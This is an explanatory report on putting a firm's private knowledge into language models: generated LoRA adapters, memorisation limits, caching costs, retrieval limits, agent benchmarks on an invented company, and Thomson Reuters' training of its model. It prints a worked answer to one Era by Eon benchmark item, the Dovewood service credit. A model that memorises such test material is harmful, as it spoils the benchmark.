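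BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + B⁽²⁾A⁽²⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

A 50,000-token staff handbook would be split into seven chunks and produce an adapter of rank 56. The hypernetwork processes each chunk separately, so a definition in one chunk and a clause that relies on it in another are combined only when the model applies the finished updates together.

### What the adapter loses

In one test, Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence giving a four-digit number in filler text. With the adapters, the model recalled the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256. The model accepts only 8,000 tokens, and without an adapter it failed on longer texts. But this is an easy test because the question was the same in training and testing, so the hypernetwork only had to learn to detect one kind of sentence.

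Questions about real documents were harder. The table compares the adapted model, a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, to the same model given the document. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words the answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer.

| Charakorn and colleagues | Score when reading the document | Adapter's score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, short Wikipedia passages | 0.87 | 81% |
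| DROP, passages that need calculation | 0.45 | 66% |
| ROPES, reasoning from background text | 0.75 | 91% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, combining facts | 0.34 | 86% |
| MultiFieldQA, long documents | 0.39 | 48% |
| QASPER, research papers | 0.38 | 53% |

On the long documents in the last two rows, the adapter scored only about 0.2. The reading model was also a weak comparison there, because it got only a shortened text when the document was too long. When the base model was Mistral 7B, it did about as well with an adapter for a long document as with no document, and Charakorn and colleagues could not explain why. The adapters' advantage was speed, since making one took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, while context distillation with generated questions took one to eight minutes per long document.

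An adapter can also make a model less accurate on questions unrelated to the adapter's document. When Charakorn and colleagues asked SQuAD questions with an adapter made from an unrelated text, the score was 0.10 to 0.13, against 0.18 to 0.20 for the plain model with the same unrelated text in its context. They suspect the cause is the hypernetwork's training, which included only questions about the document it was given. Zhong and colleagues found a smaller loss in a version of Doc-to-LoRA that they retrained on Qwen3-4B. With an unrelated adapter loaded, it kept 96% of the plain model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

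CLIK generates the weights for all layers together, so that each part of the adapter can depend on the others. Removing this exchange between the parts lowered the average score on six question sets from 30.0 to 11.4. The same model scored 50.4 when it read the documents instead. These scores penalise long answers, and CLIK's answers often contained the right words along with extra ones. On SQuAD, CLIK produced 82% of the words in the reference answers, against 90% for the model reading the documents, but only 39% of the words in CLIK's answers appeared in the reference answers.

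Zhong and colleagues therefore also wrote passages containing answers that a model could not already know or guess. These passages are more like private documents than Wikipedia articles are, although they are tidier than most office files.

| Zhong and colleagues, share of answers | Reading the passage | CLIK | Doc-to-LoRA, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on facts about invented people and things | 91.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% |
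| Correct for both of two passages that differ in one fact | 88.6% | 56.3% | 22.8% |
| Follows a passage that contradicts a well-known fact | 84.7% | 56.1% | 37.9% |

The middle row resembles a case with two versions of Wexcombe's contract, one with March 19 and one with June 1. With the better system, the model would get both dates right a little more than half the time.

CLIK can't yet update an existing adapter when the two firms sign an amendment. When Zhong and colleagues gave it the previous adapter and only the new text, its SQuAD score dropped from 46.3 to 25.2. The system has to read the whole document again with the amendment, which takes about 0.4 seconds for 2,048 tokens. At that rate, the 265 articles of the QuALITY test would take about five minutes. Han and colleagues, using larger models, estimated 18.5 hours for generating text about the articles and training on it.

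### A model with 284 billion weights

A firm would want a much stronger model than these. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) made adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model with 284 billion weights. Earlier systems had worked with models of up to 14 billion weights.

Training a hypernetwork against a model as large as DeepSeek is slow, so the researchers did most of the work on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The hypernetwork has a large shared core, and only the thin layers at its input and output depend on the target model. To move to DeepSeek, they replaced the thin layers and trained them first, then the whole network, on 64 H200 chips for about three days. In a small trial, a hypernetwork trained from scratch was still below 75% accuracy when the transferred ones had passed 90%.

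In training, the model received the adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document." The loss gave extra weight to tokens that the model still got wrong, which are often names and numbers. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the adapted model predicted 84.9% of the next tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% for the plain model. The test documents were old novels and PDFs from the web. The PDFs resemble a firm's files in form, but they are public, and DeepSeek may have seen some of them in training.

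This measures how well the model reconstructs the document, and a model could score high on it and still answer questions badly. At every position, the model gets the correct preceding text, even if its last prediction was wrong. To predict the renewal date, it would see "This agreement shall renew on March" and only need to add "19". A buyer who asks when the castings contract renews doesn't provide that text. Similarly, models that could recite an invented biography often failed questions about it.

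The 84.9% accuracy also averages over easy and hard tokens. The plain model already gets 63.4% right, mostly from general patterns in English and in documents, and the adapter removes about three fifths of the remaining errors. If errors were independent, the adapted model would write ten tokens in a row correctly only 19% of the time. Devine and colleagues describe the system as a basis for further training on real tasks, including answering questions with the document still in the context.

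Document length is another limit. The hypernetwork was trained on up to 4,096 tokens and failed quickly on longer inputs. At 8,192 tokens the adapter helped by at most about 3 points, and at 16,384 the adapted model predicted about a quarter of the tokens correctly, far fewer than the plain model. A 50,000-token handbook would need 13 adapters, and Wexcombe would have to either combine them or search for the right one, which is retrieval again. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes a small trained module that combines the hypernetwork's internal representations of several documents and turns the result into one adapter of fixed size. On questions about several documents, this did better than merging the weights of the finished adapters.

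### A small expert that passes on four vectors

*Generation-Augmented Generation* proposes storing private knowledge in the weights of a small model and leaving the large model's weights unchanged. The small model, which has 1.7 billion weights, continues pretraining on a field's documents and is then fine-tuned on questions and answers. When a question arrives, the small model writes some background. The system compresses the small model's activations into four vectors and puts these, rather than the text, into the large model's prompt in place of four tokens. A router decides which small model to use, if any, and chose correctly for 99.6% of questions.

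*Generation-Augmented Generation* tests its system on two scientific fields, catalytic materials and adjuvants (substances that strengthen a vaccine's effect), with GPT-4o as the judge. On materials, the system's answers scored 8.40 on average, against 7.92 for an adapter fine-tuned on the same questions, 6.75 for retrieval, and 6.08 for the plain model. The adapter lowered the model's accuracy on general questions from 42.2% to 37.7%, while the new system scored 42.4%. The new system also needed less than half as much computation per question as retrieval.

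The comparison favours the new system because its expert was trained on questions from the same benchmarks, while the model reading the retrieved passages was not. The documents are scientific papers, which are specialised but not private. Answers are mostly scored on how close they are in meaning to a reference answer. Four vectors may be enough to store the gist of a field but not the exact date in a contract. Each field also needs its own trained expert, so the method suits a slowly changing body of knowledge better than a drive full of new documents.

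### Exact names and numbers

A small adapter also has enough room for a long document. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per weight in small adapters. At that rate, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a model with 7 billion weights could hold 10 megabytes, while a 50,000-token handbook is about 0.2 megabytes of plain text. Supervised fine-tuning also stored most of the secrets that the researchers planted in the training data, so Wexcombe should guard an adapter as carefully as the document it was trained on.

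Recall still falls as an adapter takes in more facts, as it did in Figuerola Hurtado's tests. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) adds that a higher rank helps but stores less per added weight. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, found a formula for this trade-off. They trained adapters of many ranks r on texts of many lengths ℓ and measured ΔL, the drop in average next-token loss:

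ΔL = C r^α ℓ^(−β) + b

C, α and β are positive constants, fitted separately for each model and kind of text, and the formula explained more than 98% of the variation. Ignoring b, a text k times as long needs a rank k^(β/α) times as high for the same gain. Doc-to-LoRA and the Internalizer both raise the rank in proportion to a document's length, which is enough to maintain the gain only if β is no larger than α. The formula comes from adapters trained in the ordinary way, so it may not hold for generated ones.

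Even a low average loss does not guarantee an exact answer. If the model always writes its most probable next token, it will always write a token with a probability above 0.5, because no other token can be more probable. Now take a ten-token sentence from the contract in which the model gives nine tokens a probability of 1 but gives the "19" in "March 19" a probability of only 0.3. The average loss is 0.12, far below the 0.69 that a probability of 0.5 gives, yet the model will write "March 20" if it gives "20" a probability of 0.4. Xu, Hong and colleagues found that a few such tokens stayed below 0.5 even at high ranks. The first of them usually marked the place where the model's recitation went wrong, and one error tended to make the text after it wrong too.

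They also had models memorise phone books of names and numbers, using adapters on a single layer. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B recalled 2% of the numbers exactly at rank 1, 85% at rank 16 and all of them at rank 64. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 59% at rank 64, but it also reached 100% when training concentrated on the tokens it had not yet learned.

An adapter can store Marta Quill's extension exactly, but in those results it took hundreds of passes over the list. A hypernetwork processes a document once, with no check on what the adapted model can recall. For passwords, licence keys, part numbers and legal wording, where one wrong character makes the answer useless, looking up the exact text in the file would be safer.

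### The price of a thousand questions a day

If Wexcombe's staff ask 1,000 questions a day about the 50,000-token handbook, a model that reads the whole handbook each time takes in 50 million tokens a day. Retrieving four 1,000-token chunks per question cuts this to 4 million. With an adapter, the model reads only the questions, perhaps 50,000 tokens a day.

Providers charge much less for text that a model has just read, because they store the model's internal state after it reads the handbook and reuse it for later prompts that begin with the same text. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens but only $0.20 for cached ones. OpenAI charges $10 and $1 for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price on Anthropic's September rate card for Claude Mythos 5.1, and the table assumes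 the same ratio for Fable 5.2. With a question every half minute or so, the cache should rarely expire during the working day.

| Cost of input per day | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole handbook, full price | $400 | $500 | $5.00 |
| Whole handbook, cached | $10.50 | $51 | $0.51 |
| Four retrieved chunks, full price | $32 | $40 | $0.40 |

The answers cost the same in every row. With Fable 5.2, reading the whole cached handbook is cheaper than retrieving four chunks, and the search can't miss anything because there is no search. In general, if N is the length of the document and retrieval supplies 4,000 tokens, the cached document is cheaper when

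N < 4,000 × (full price / cached price)

This gives 160,000 tokens for Fable 5.2 and 40,000 for GPT-6 Astra, ignoring the small cost of storage. Retrieval is still better when questions are infrequent or the collection is large. At ten questions a day, the cache would expire between questions, and each reading would cost $0.40 with Fable 5.2, compared with about $0.03 for retrieval. If Wexcombe's shared drive holds 100 million tokens, reading all of it at the cached price would cost $20 per question, even if a model could accept that much text.

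Adapters are harder to price this way. Making one requires access to a model's activations and weights, so Wexcombe would need to run an open model on its own or rented chips and pay for computing time instead of tokens. The fair comparison is again with a cached document. In Zhong and colleagues' measurements with 2,048-token texts, the first word of an answer took 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with a cached text. But the adapter took up 40.5 MiB, compared with 288 MiB for the cache, and a server handling 32 different documents at once produced about 60% more text per second with adapters than with caches.

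With one CLIK adapter for every 2,048 tokens, the handbook would need 25 adapters. They would take about 11 seconds to make and about 1 GiB to store, compared with roughly 7 GiB for the cache. Zhong and colleagues did not test documents of that length. They also describe a smaller version that generates only one of the six thin matrices in each layer and shares the rest among all documents. It would need about 70 MiB for the handbook, and its average score in their tests was 26.4, compared with 30.0 for the full version.

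The CLIK adapter saves money but makes the model less accurate. On invented facts, the model was right 91.4% of the time when it read the passage and 67.4% with the adapter. If that gap held for the handbook, 1,000 questions a day would produce 240 more wrong answers, which is probably not worth saving about $10 a day at Fable 5.2's cached price. The adapter makes more sense where memory is scarce, such as on a laptop or a server that handles thousands of documents at once.

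Changing the model also creates recurring work. When Wexcombe moves to a newer model, it can give that model the same handbook or the same retrieved chunks on the first day. Its adapters would not work on the new model, because they fit only the weights they were made for. With Doc-to-LoRA, somebody would have to train a new hypernetwork before Wexcombe could remake the adapters, and for CLIK that training took about 39,000 GPU-hours. The Internalizer's shared core would reduce this work. Firms that let a provider adapt a model for them have a similar problem. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing fine-tuned models remain available only until OpenAI retires their base models.

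## An agent searching one simulated company's records

When one wrong character makes an answer useless, looking up the file is safer than relying on the weights, but only if the search finds the right file. The retrieval pipeline in the news experiments searched once per question, and the model answered from the results. Researchers have since measured where a single search fails, and many developers now use agents, which can search repeatedly. In September 2026, researchers at the software company Eon tested such agents on an invented company's records, which no model can have seen in training.

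### What a single vector can represent

An embedding model's vectors all have the same length, usually between 1,000 and 4,000 numbers. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out how many different groups of documents such vectors can pick out. Suppose a store holds n documents and every possible group of k documents is the right answer to some question. For the search to be robust, each document in the correct group should score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is the margin.

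Take two questions with different answers. Some document i belongs only to one group and some document j only to the other, so one question's vector must favor i over j by 2γ while the other's favors j over i by 2γ. This is possible only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the dth power of the radius, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ questions. If C(n, k) is the number of possible groups, then

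d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a search over a million documents needs vectors of at least 12 numbers to be able to return any pair, 425 for any group of 100 and 3,296 for any group of 1,000. Finding any four records among 100,000 at Wexcombe would need at least 18. These are lower bounds, and real models need longer vectors, but they still look easily able to handle a firm's everyday questions.

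Embedding models nevertheless failed a simple test called LIMIT. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions about who likes a particular thing. Two documents answer each question, and the questions use nearly every possible pair from a set of just 46 documents. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. BM25, an old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question, was close to perfect. *Latent Terms* (2026) repeated the test and got similar results.

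The length of the vectors can't be the main reason. Weller and colleagues needed only 12 numbers per vector when they adjusted the vectors directly to fit a version with only the 46 documents, but real models with up to 4,096 numbers per vector could not solve it. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that vectors whose length grows only in proportion to k × log n can separate groups of k documents almost as well as vectors of any length.

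Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the failure to the step that turns a question into a vector. On 20 datasets, they kept the document vectors fixed and calculated a good vector for each question from the known answer. On nearly every dataset, these vectors found at least 95% of the right documents. Trained embedding models rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. Further training on similar questions helped mostly on the training questions themselves. On LIMIT, a model with 4 billion weights learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones. A model that keeps many vectors per text, and so can match individual words, found 99.8%.

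Word matching does worse when the question and the document use different words for the same thing. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by almost 90%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. At Wexcombe, a word search would find the extension 4417 at once, but a buyer's search for late signatures would miss an email in which the castings supplier writes "no rush on the paperwork". A firm can run both kinds of search, but both can miss records that share neither words nor an obvious subject with the question.

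### Similar records in a long context

Company records are harder to search than web pages because they resemble one another more. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, who built the *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* collection of generated office files, compared sampled documents with their ten nearest neighbors. The average cosine similarity was 0.83 in both a real software company's documents and their invented company's, but 0.69 in a collection of web pages. Drafts, reminders and last year's version would all closely resemble Wexcombe's signed castings contract.

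One response is to retrieve more records and let the model pick out the relevant ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMEnterprise-Bench* on 7,140 messages, emails, notes, slides and figures from 30 simulated projects. The search found 41% of the records needed for an answer when it retrieved 10 per question, and 65% when it retrieved 100. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 52.6% correct answers to 75.9%, so a strong model can use a long context well. The weakest models did not improve, and Qwen3.5-2B did slightly worse with 100 records.

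Long contexts lower accuracy in many tests, an effect researchers call context rot. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, was right on 93.5% of examples with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but on 74.5% of those around 20,000. The longer examples may be harder for other reasons. But in a test that controlled the length, Jev and two other models did worst when the decisive sentence was near the middle of the text.

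Length may matter less than what the extra text contains. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports 126,473 trials on five small open models. With neutral filler, four of them kept an accuracy of 0.97 or more up to 4,000 tokens, and one kept it up to 32,000. Adding one statement that gave a competing value for the same item multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. The model's attention to the right evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%.

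These models are tiny, but larger ones also struggle with near-copies. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on word lists about 128,000 tokens long. One task was to find five consecutive words in alphabetical order. Several models did well on the plain tasks, but accuracy fell sharply on harder versions, such as one with eight decoy sequences that were in order except for one swapped pair. An agent has a similar problem when a contract gives a renewal date of March 19 and a draft gives June 1. Retrieving more records makes the context more likely to include the right date, but also more likely to include a wrong one.

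### From one search to many

An agent can keep searching after it sees its first results. It can try different words, open a promising file, look for a phrase inside it and search another system for a name it finds there. To answer the earlier question about who makes the product a podcast was named after, an agent can look up the podcast, find that the product is the iPod and then search for the iPod's maker.

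Suresh, Mak and colleagues (*AgenticRAG*, 2026) built such a system at Microsoft on top of ordinary company search, with tools to search, find, open and summarize. On BRIGHT, a test whose questions share few words with the documents that answer them, the system's top result was right 49.6% of the time, 21.8 points better than the best embedding model. On FinanceBench's questions about company filings, it answered 92% correctly, within 2 points of a model that received the right evidence. In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, the change from a single search to repeated tool use mattered most.

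Tools also give access to records that text search handles badly. Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkSurface-Bench*, tested four models on 1,151 questions about office files. Some questions needed documents, some needed tables, and some needed a map of which files depend on which. Without any tools, the models scored between 0% and 2.4%, so they could have learned very few of the answers in training. With document search alone they scored 19% to 23%, and almost nothing on table questions, because search can't find a total that isn't written in any document. With all the tools they scored 49% to 76%.

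Liang and colleagues then told the agents which kinds of source each question needed and removed the other tools. The agents went to the right kinds of source almost every time but still answered only 56% to 75% of the questions correctly. Many of the remaining mistakes came on questions that required combining several kinds of source.

### A company generated from a seed

Gruenbaum, Porat and four colleagues at Eon (2026) wanted to test agents on something closer to a whole firm. They couldn't use customers' records, which are confidential, and a real company's records come without a list of correct answers. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* describes a program that invents a company. The program takes an industry, a size, a type of business, a list of software and a random seed, and generates employees, customers, deals, support tickets, calls and documents that all refer to one another. The same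 inputs always produce the same company.

Simulators of real products then provide access to these data. The simulated Salesforce holds customers, contracts and deals, Zendesk holds support tickets, Gong holds recorded sales calls with transcripts, and Jira holds engineering tasks. Each customer's history is consistent across all four. Because code generated the records, code can also calculate the right answers.

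In the first test, nine models each answered 33 questions three times about a small company with 40 customers and 240 tickets. The agents could not run code. They started with three tools, one to list the systems, one to describe a system's functions and one to call a function, so they had to find out which of about 290 functions would help. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 76.8% of its answers correct, and GPT-5.4 mini did worst, with 42.4%. Average accuracy was 92.6% on questions that needed only a simple filter and 3.7% on questions that needed a chain of lookups. At list prices, each answer cost about 39 cents.

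The later tests use a much larger financial-technology firm with 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets, 3,506 recorded calls, 2,500 deals and 2,367 documents. The firm is supposed to have 1,000 employees, but the generator created records for only 40.

### Questions whose rules are written down

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) first tested agents on 27 questions about this firm. Every rule needed for an answer is in either the question or a company document. One question is what percentage of customers in each of three size classes have an open urgent support ticket. To answer it, an agent has to match 250 customers in Salesforce with 3,000 tickets in Zendesk and get all three percentages right.

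Six models each used one or both of two agent programs. Both programs gave access to the same business systems, but only one let the model write and run Python code. With code, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 25 of the 27 questions, GPT-6 Astra 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol 22. Without code, GPT-6 Astra answered 8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 1. To save money, Gruenbaum and colleagues did not run the Claude models without code on these questions.

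Code helps so much because the model no longer has to read every record. At 1,000 characters each, 3,000 tickets would come to 3 million characters. In the program without code, each tool result could have at most 32,000 characters, so reading all the tickets would use 94 of the 165 permitted calls and put roughly 750,000 tokens in the context. The model would then have to count the tickets without a mistake. A script can read the same tickets, count them and return three numbers.

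Each model tried each question only once, so the differences among the top four mean little. But the result suggests that the volume of records is no longer much of an obstacle when the rules are clear. A strong agent could probably count the Wexcombe supplier contracts that renew next quarter if the dates are in a database and everyone agrees on which contracts to include.

### A credit promised on a call

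Gruenbaum and colleagues then wrote eight questions that each depend on what they call a hidden fact. Neither the question nor any document states the fact. The record that seems to hold the answer is misleading, and the evidence is in other records. In one question, an agent has to work out the service credit (a discount for poor service) that the firm owes a customer, Dovewood Analytics. A correct answer includes the percentage, the first month and the number of months covered.

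Salesforce is the obvious place to look. It lists one contract for Dovewood, running from September 19, 2023 to September 19, 2024, with 0 in the service-credit field. An agent that stops here will answer that the firm owes nothing.

Gong has 23 recorded calls with Dovewood. At the end of the call on August 22, 2024, the salesperson, Ana Dalewick, promises a credit that she admits is not in the contract paperwork yet. It is "five points off for every calendar month of this term" in which Dovewood has had to open an urgent ticket, starting from the first such month and capped at fifteen percent. She gives no dates and no total, so the agent has to look up the tickets in Zendesk.

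Dovewood has opened eleven tickets there, four of them urgent. Their dates are December 6, 2023, and March 1, May 31 and September 18, 2024, which fall in four different months of the contract. If m is the number of such months, the credit is

min(5m, 15) = min(20, 15) = 15 percent

It starts in December 2023, and the contract ends in September 2024, which makes ten months counting both. The correct answer is 15%, December 2023 and ten months, and the program marks a run wrong if any of the three is incorrect.

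An agent that missed the last urgent ticket, which came after the call, would count three months and still get the correct answer of 15%. Even so, only 10 of 36 runs were correct. An agent has to suspect that the zero in Salesforce isn't the full answer, find one remark among 23 calls and apply it to records in two other systems.

A real finance department might also dispute the answer. Many contracts allow only written changes, and a salesperson may not have the authority to promise a discount. The benchmark treats Dalewick's promise as binding. An assistant at a real firm would do better to report the promise, point out that the contract doesn't include it and leave the decision to someone with authority.

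### Finding the right record among several

Each of the six models tried the eight questions three times with each program, for 24 runs per agent. The table also repeats the scores on the 27 questions with written rules.

| Gruenbaum and colleagues, correct answers | Written rules, no code (of 27) | Written rules, code (of 27) | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
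| Claude Fable 5.1 | not run | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Success on written rules is a poor predictor of success on hidden facts. Claude Sonnet 5 matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the 27 questions but got a third as many hidden-fact runs right. Running code had tripled GPT-6 Astra's score on written rules but made no clear difference on hidden facts. It helps an agent read many records, but not work out which ones the company trusts.

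The eight questions also differed greatly in difficulty.

| Question | What the agent has to notice | Correct runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Departed contact | a remark on a call that someone has left the customer's staff | 21 |
| Dropped purchase | a remark that an outage, not timing, ended the deal | 13 |
| Committed sales | the method behind an old sales report | 12 |
| Lost deal | a remark that the deal was waiting for an engineering task | 10 |
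| Service credit | Dalewick's promise | 10 |
| Conflicting amounts | a field that identifies the official one of two sales systems | 7 |
| Signed proposal | which offer was still valid on the day of signing | 1 |
| Roadmap | which of two engineering projects is still in use | 0 |

The strongest agents were good at working out a method from its results. For the question on committed sales, an old report gives an amount for each of a salesperson's deals but not the rules that produced the amounts. The agent has to infer the rules and apply them to today's deals. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got this right in all 12 of their runs, and no other model got it right in any run.

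Almost every agent failed when it had to use a date to choose between similar records. In the signed-proposal question, a customer received several renewal offers with different price increases. Each offer gave the last day its price was valid, and only one was still valid when the customer signed. For example, if Wexcombe's castings supplier had sent offers valid until January 31, February 28 and March 31, and the two firms signed on March 19, they could only have signed the last one.

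One of the 72 runs on the signed-proposal and roadmap questions was correct. It came from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weakest models. The abstract gives the total as 84 runs, but the results give 72, which matches twelve agents trying each of the two questions three times.

This is worse than chance, since picking one of the three offers at random would have been right in about 12 of 36 runs. Something in the records probably led the agents to the same wrong offer, perhaps its file name or its place in a list. The official answer may also depend on a convention that a reasonable employee would not share. This is hard to rule out because Gruenbaum and colleagues have not measured how well people do on these questions.

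The four agents that used Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra averaged only 7 to 17 tool calls on these two questions, compared with 17 to 109 on the other six. They never declined to answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues think the agents found a plausible value and stopped looking, but the researchers can't check because they didn't save the answers or the calls. This is the most worrying kind of failure for a firm, because a quick and confident answer gives the reader no reason to open the file.

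### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An experienced employee at the simulated company would find most of these questions easy. She would know that sales forecasts use the Salesforce amounts and that the engineers moved their roadmap to a new project. New employees learn such facts in their first few weeks, usually by asking someone.

But the benchmark tests only knowledge that appears in the company's records. Gruenbaum and colleagues made sure that the records contained enough evidence for every answer, because they could not have graded the answers otherwise. If Wexcombe's purchasing manager knows from experience that the castings supplier doesn't mind a late signature, but has never mentioned it in an email or on a recorded call, an agent can't find that out by searching. The inequality from the start of this report applies to agents too, because a search can only add to the context what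 the records contain.

How much an agent can find therefore depends on how much the firm records. Four of the eight questions required a remark from a call transcript. At a firm that doesn't record its calls, Dalewick's promise would exist only in the memories of the three people on the call.

Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest that firms write such facts down where agents can read them. At Wexcombe, a page of notes might say that only the PDF in the legal folder is the signed contract and that the purchasing office's spreadsheet of renewal dates is out of date. A page is short enough to include in the context of every question, so there would be little reason to train it into a model's weights. The notes would turn hidden facts into written rules, which the strongest agents already handle well. Nobody has tested this on the eight questions, and somebody would have to keep the notes current.

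### How much one invented company can show

These results come from only eight questions about one generated company. The best agent's 18 correct runs out of 24 are compatible with a true success rate from 55% to 88%. The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests, because it treats the runs as independent, and three attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Each question was also designed so that the obvious answer is wrong. In ordinary work at a real firm, the obvious record is usually right, so the scores don't show how often an agent would mislead its users.

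The questions are easier than real ones in some ways. In the four that depend on a call, the relevant remark always ends the call and has nothing to do with the rest of the conversation. Real promises are vaguer, and people often correct them later. The agents could also read all the firm's records, whereas at a real company access permissions would hide many records from most users.

Another weakness is that the text comes from templates, which Gruenbaum and colleagues acknowledge can't match the variety and mistakes of human writing. They raised their generated companies' average realism score from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100, but they did so by repeatedly fixing whatever the scoring flagged, so the final score mainly shows that the generator now meets their own criteria. Eon supplies generated companies to clients, which gives it an interest in showing that they are realistic and that agents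 still need testing.

The runs date from September 2026, and newer models may do better. The wide gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that agents get better at finding hidden facts quickly as models get stronger. The two questions that nearly all agents failed would be the most useful for measuring further progress.

### Email tasks and revised records

Two other tests suggest that these difficulties are not limited to Eon's simulator. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 206 office tasks, such as sorting messages into folders and arranging meetings, in an invented mailbox with 65 messages, a calendar and a contact list. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 33.5% of the tasks, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. So most of its mistakes were valid actions that did the wrong thing or left the task unfinished.

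The result is hard to compare with Eon's because the agents had to act as well as answer, and the models were older. Each model also had only one attempt. Singh and colleagues found that 54 of the tasks might need tools or mailboxes that the agents lacked, but excluding these lowered the best score to 28.3%. The simulated mailbox also kept showing the original messages after an agent changed something, which could confuse an agent checking its own work. The low scores can't be due to a large store of records, because the agents had only 65 messages to search.

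MMEnterprise-Bench is closer to the problem of choosing between offers. Its simulated colleagues correct and revise one another's figures, and the old versions stay in the records. With 50 retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 78% of questions that needed a single stated fact, but only 55% of those where sources disagreed and 56% of those where the answer depended on the date.

In one example, a team first recorded 43 interviews, then corrected the number to 34 in a revised memo, which also added a row with the value 23. An entry in another system still had an older value, 32. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 instead of 23 when asked for the value in the new row. Lee and colleagues used a single search with a fixed number of records, so it isn't clear whether an agent that could open the memo and compare its versions would have made the same mistake.

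## Thomson Reuters and other firms that trained models on their own material

Eon's company existed only in a generator's output, but a few real firms have trained models on text they own. The best-documented recent case is Thomson, a language model that Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. The company owns the news agency Reuters and sells access to Westlaw (legal research), Practical Law (guidance written by lawyers) and Checkpoint (tax material). In the long technical report *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how they trained the model.

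This archive is a partial stand-in for private files. Competitors can't train on it, and much of it is missing from the open web. But editors prepared it for paying readers, so it is tidier than most firms' files. It also includes court opinions, which are public records, and the starting model had probably been trained on some of them.

### From an archive to training text

The team started from Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights that anyone can download. Working with Imperial College London, it first changed how the model answers politically sensitive questions. This step took only 210 GPU-hours and produced an intermediate model called Snowdon. It was not meant to teach the model any law.

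Continued pretraining then used 200 billion tokens, which the data company DatologyAI helped select from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text. About a third were documents from the archive, a third were rewritten versions of such documents, and a third were general text, including web pages, mathematics and code. The selection removed duplicates, low-quality documents and text that overlapped with test questions.

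The rewriting resembles the methods that other researchers tried on company filings. One court opinion, on Wisconsin's transfer of prisoners to other prisons, became a case study with the main legal questions, an analysis and a short quiz with answers. DatologyAI developed its recipe on two small open models and used public text in place of the archive, so even this project used substitutes for most of its experiments.

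Post-training used the archive again. A language model wrote questions that a particular document answers, so the document could serve as the answer key. The model in training reasoned about each question without seeing the document, while a second model that had the document gave it one hint at a time. A judge that could also see the document then picked a better and a worse answer from several candidates.

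These pairs went into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. For a question x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, training reduces

L = −log σ(β [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]) + α L_SFT

Here h is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's new probabilities and those from before this stage, averaged over the answer's tokens. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the difference. L_SFT is the ordinary loss for writing out the better answer. Without it, both answers could become less probable, as long as the worse one fell faster. Chen and colleagues made α large where an answer had to state exact facts, and small or zero where the choice was mostly about style.

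### Training the model to search

Thomson still searches the archive when it does legal research. A planner divides the question into topics, and several copies of the model, called researchers, separately look for evidence on one topic each. Another step condenses the documents they find, which often exceed 50,000 tokens, and a reporter writes the answer with citations.

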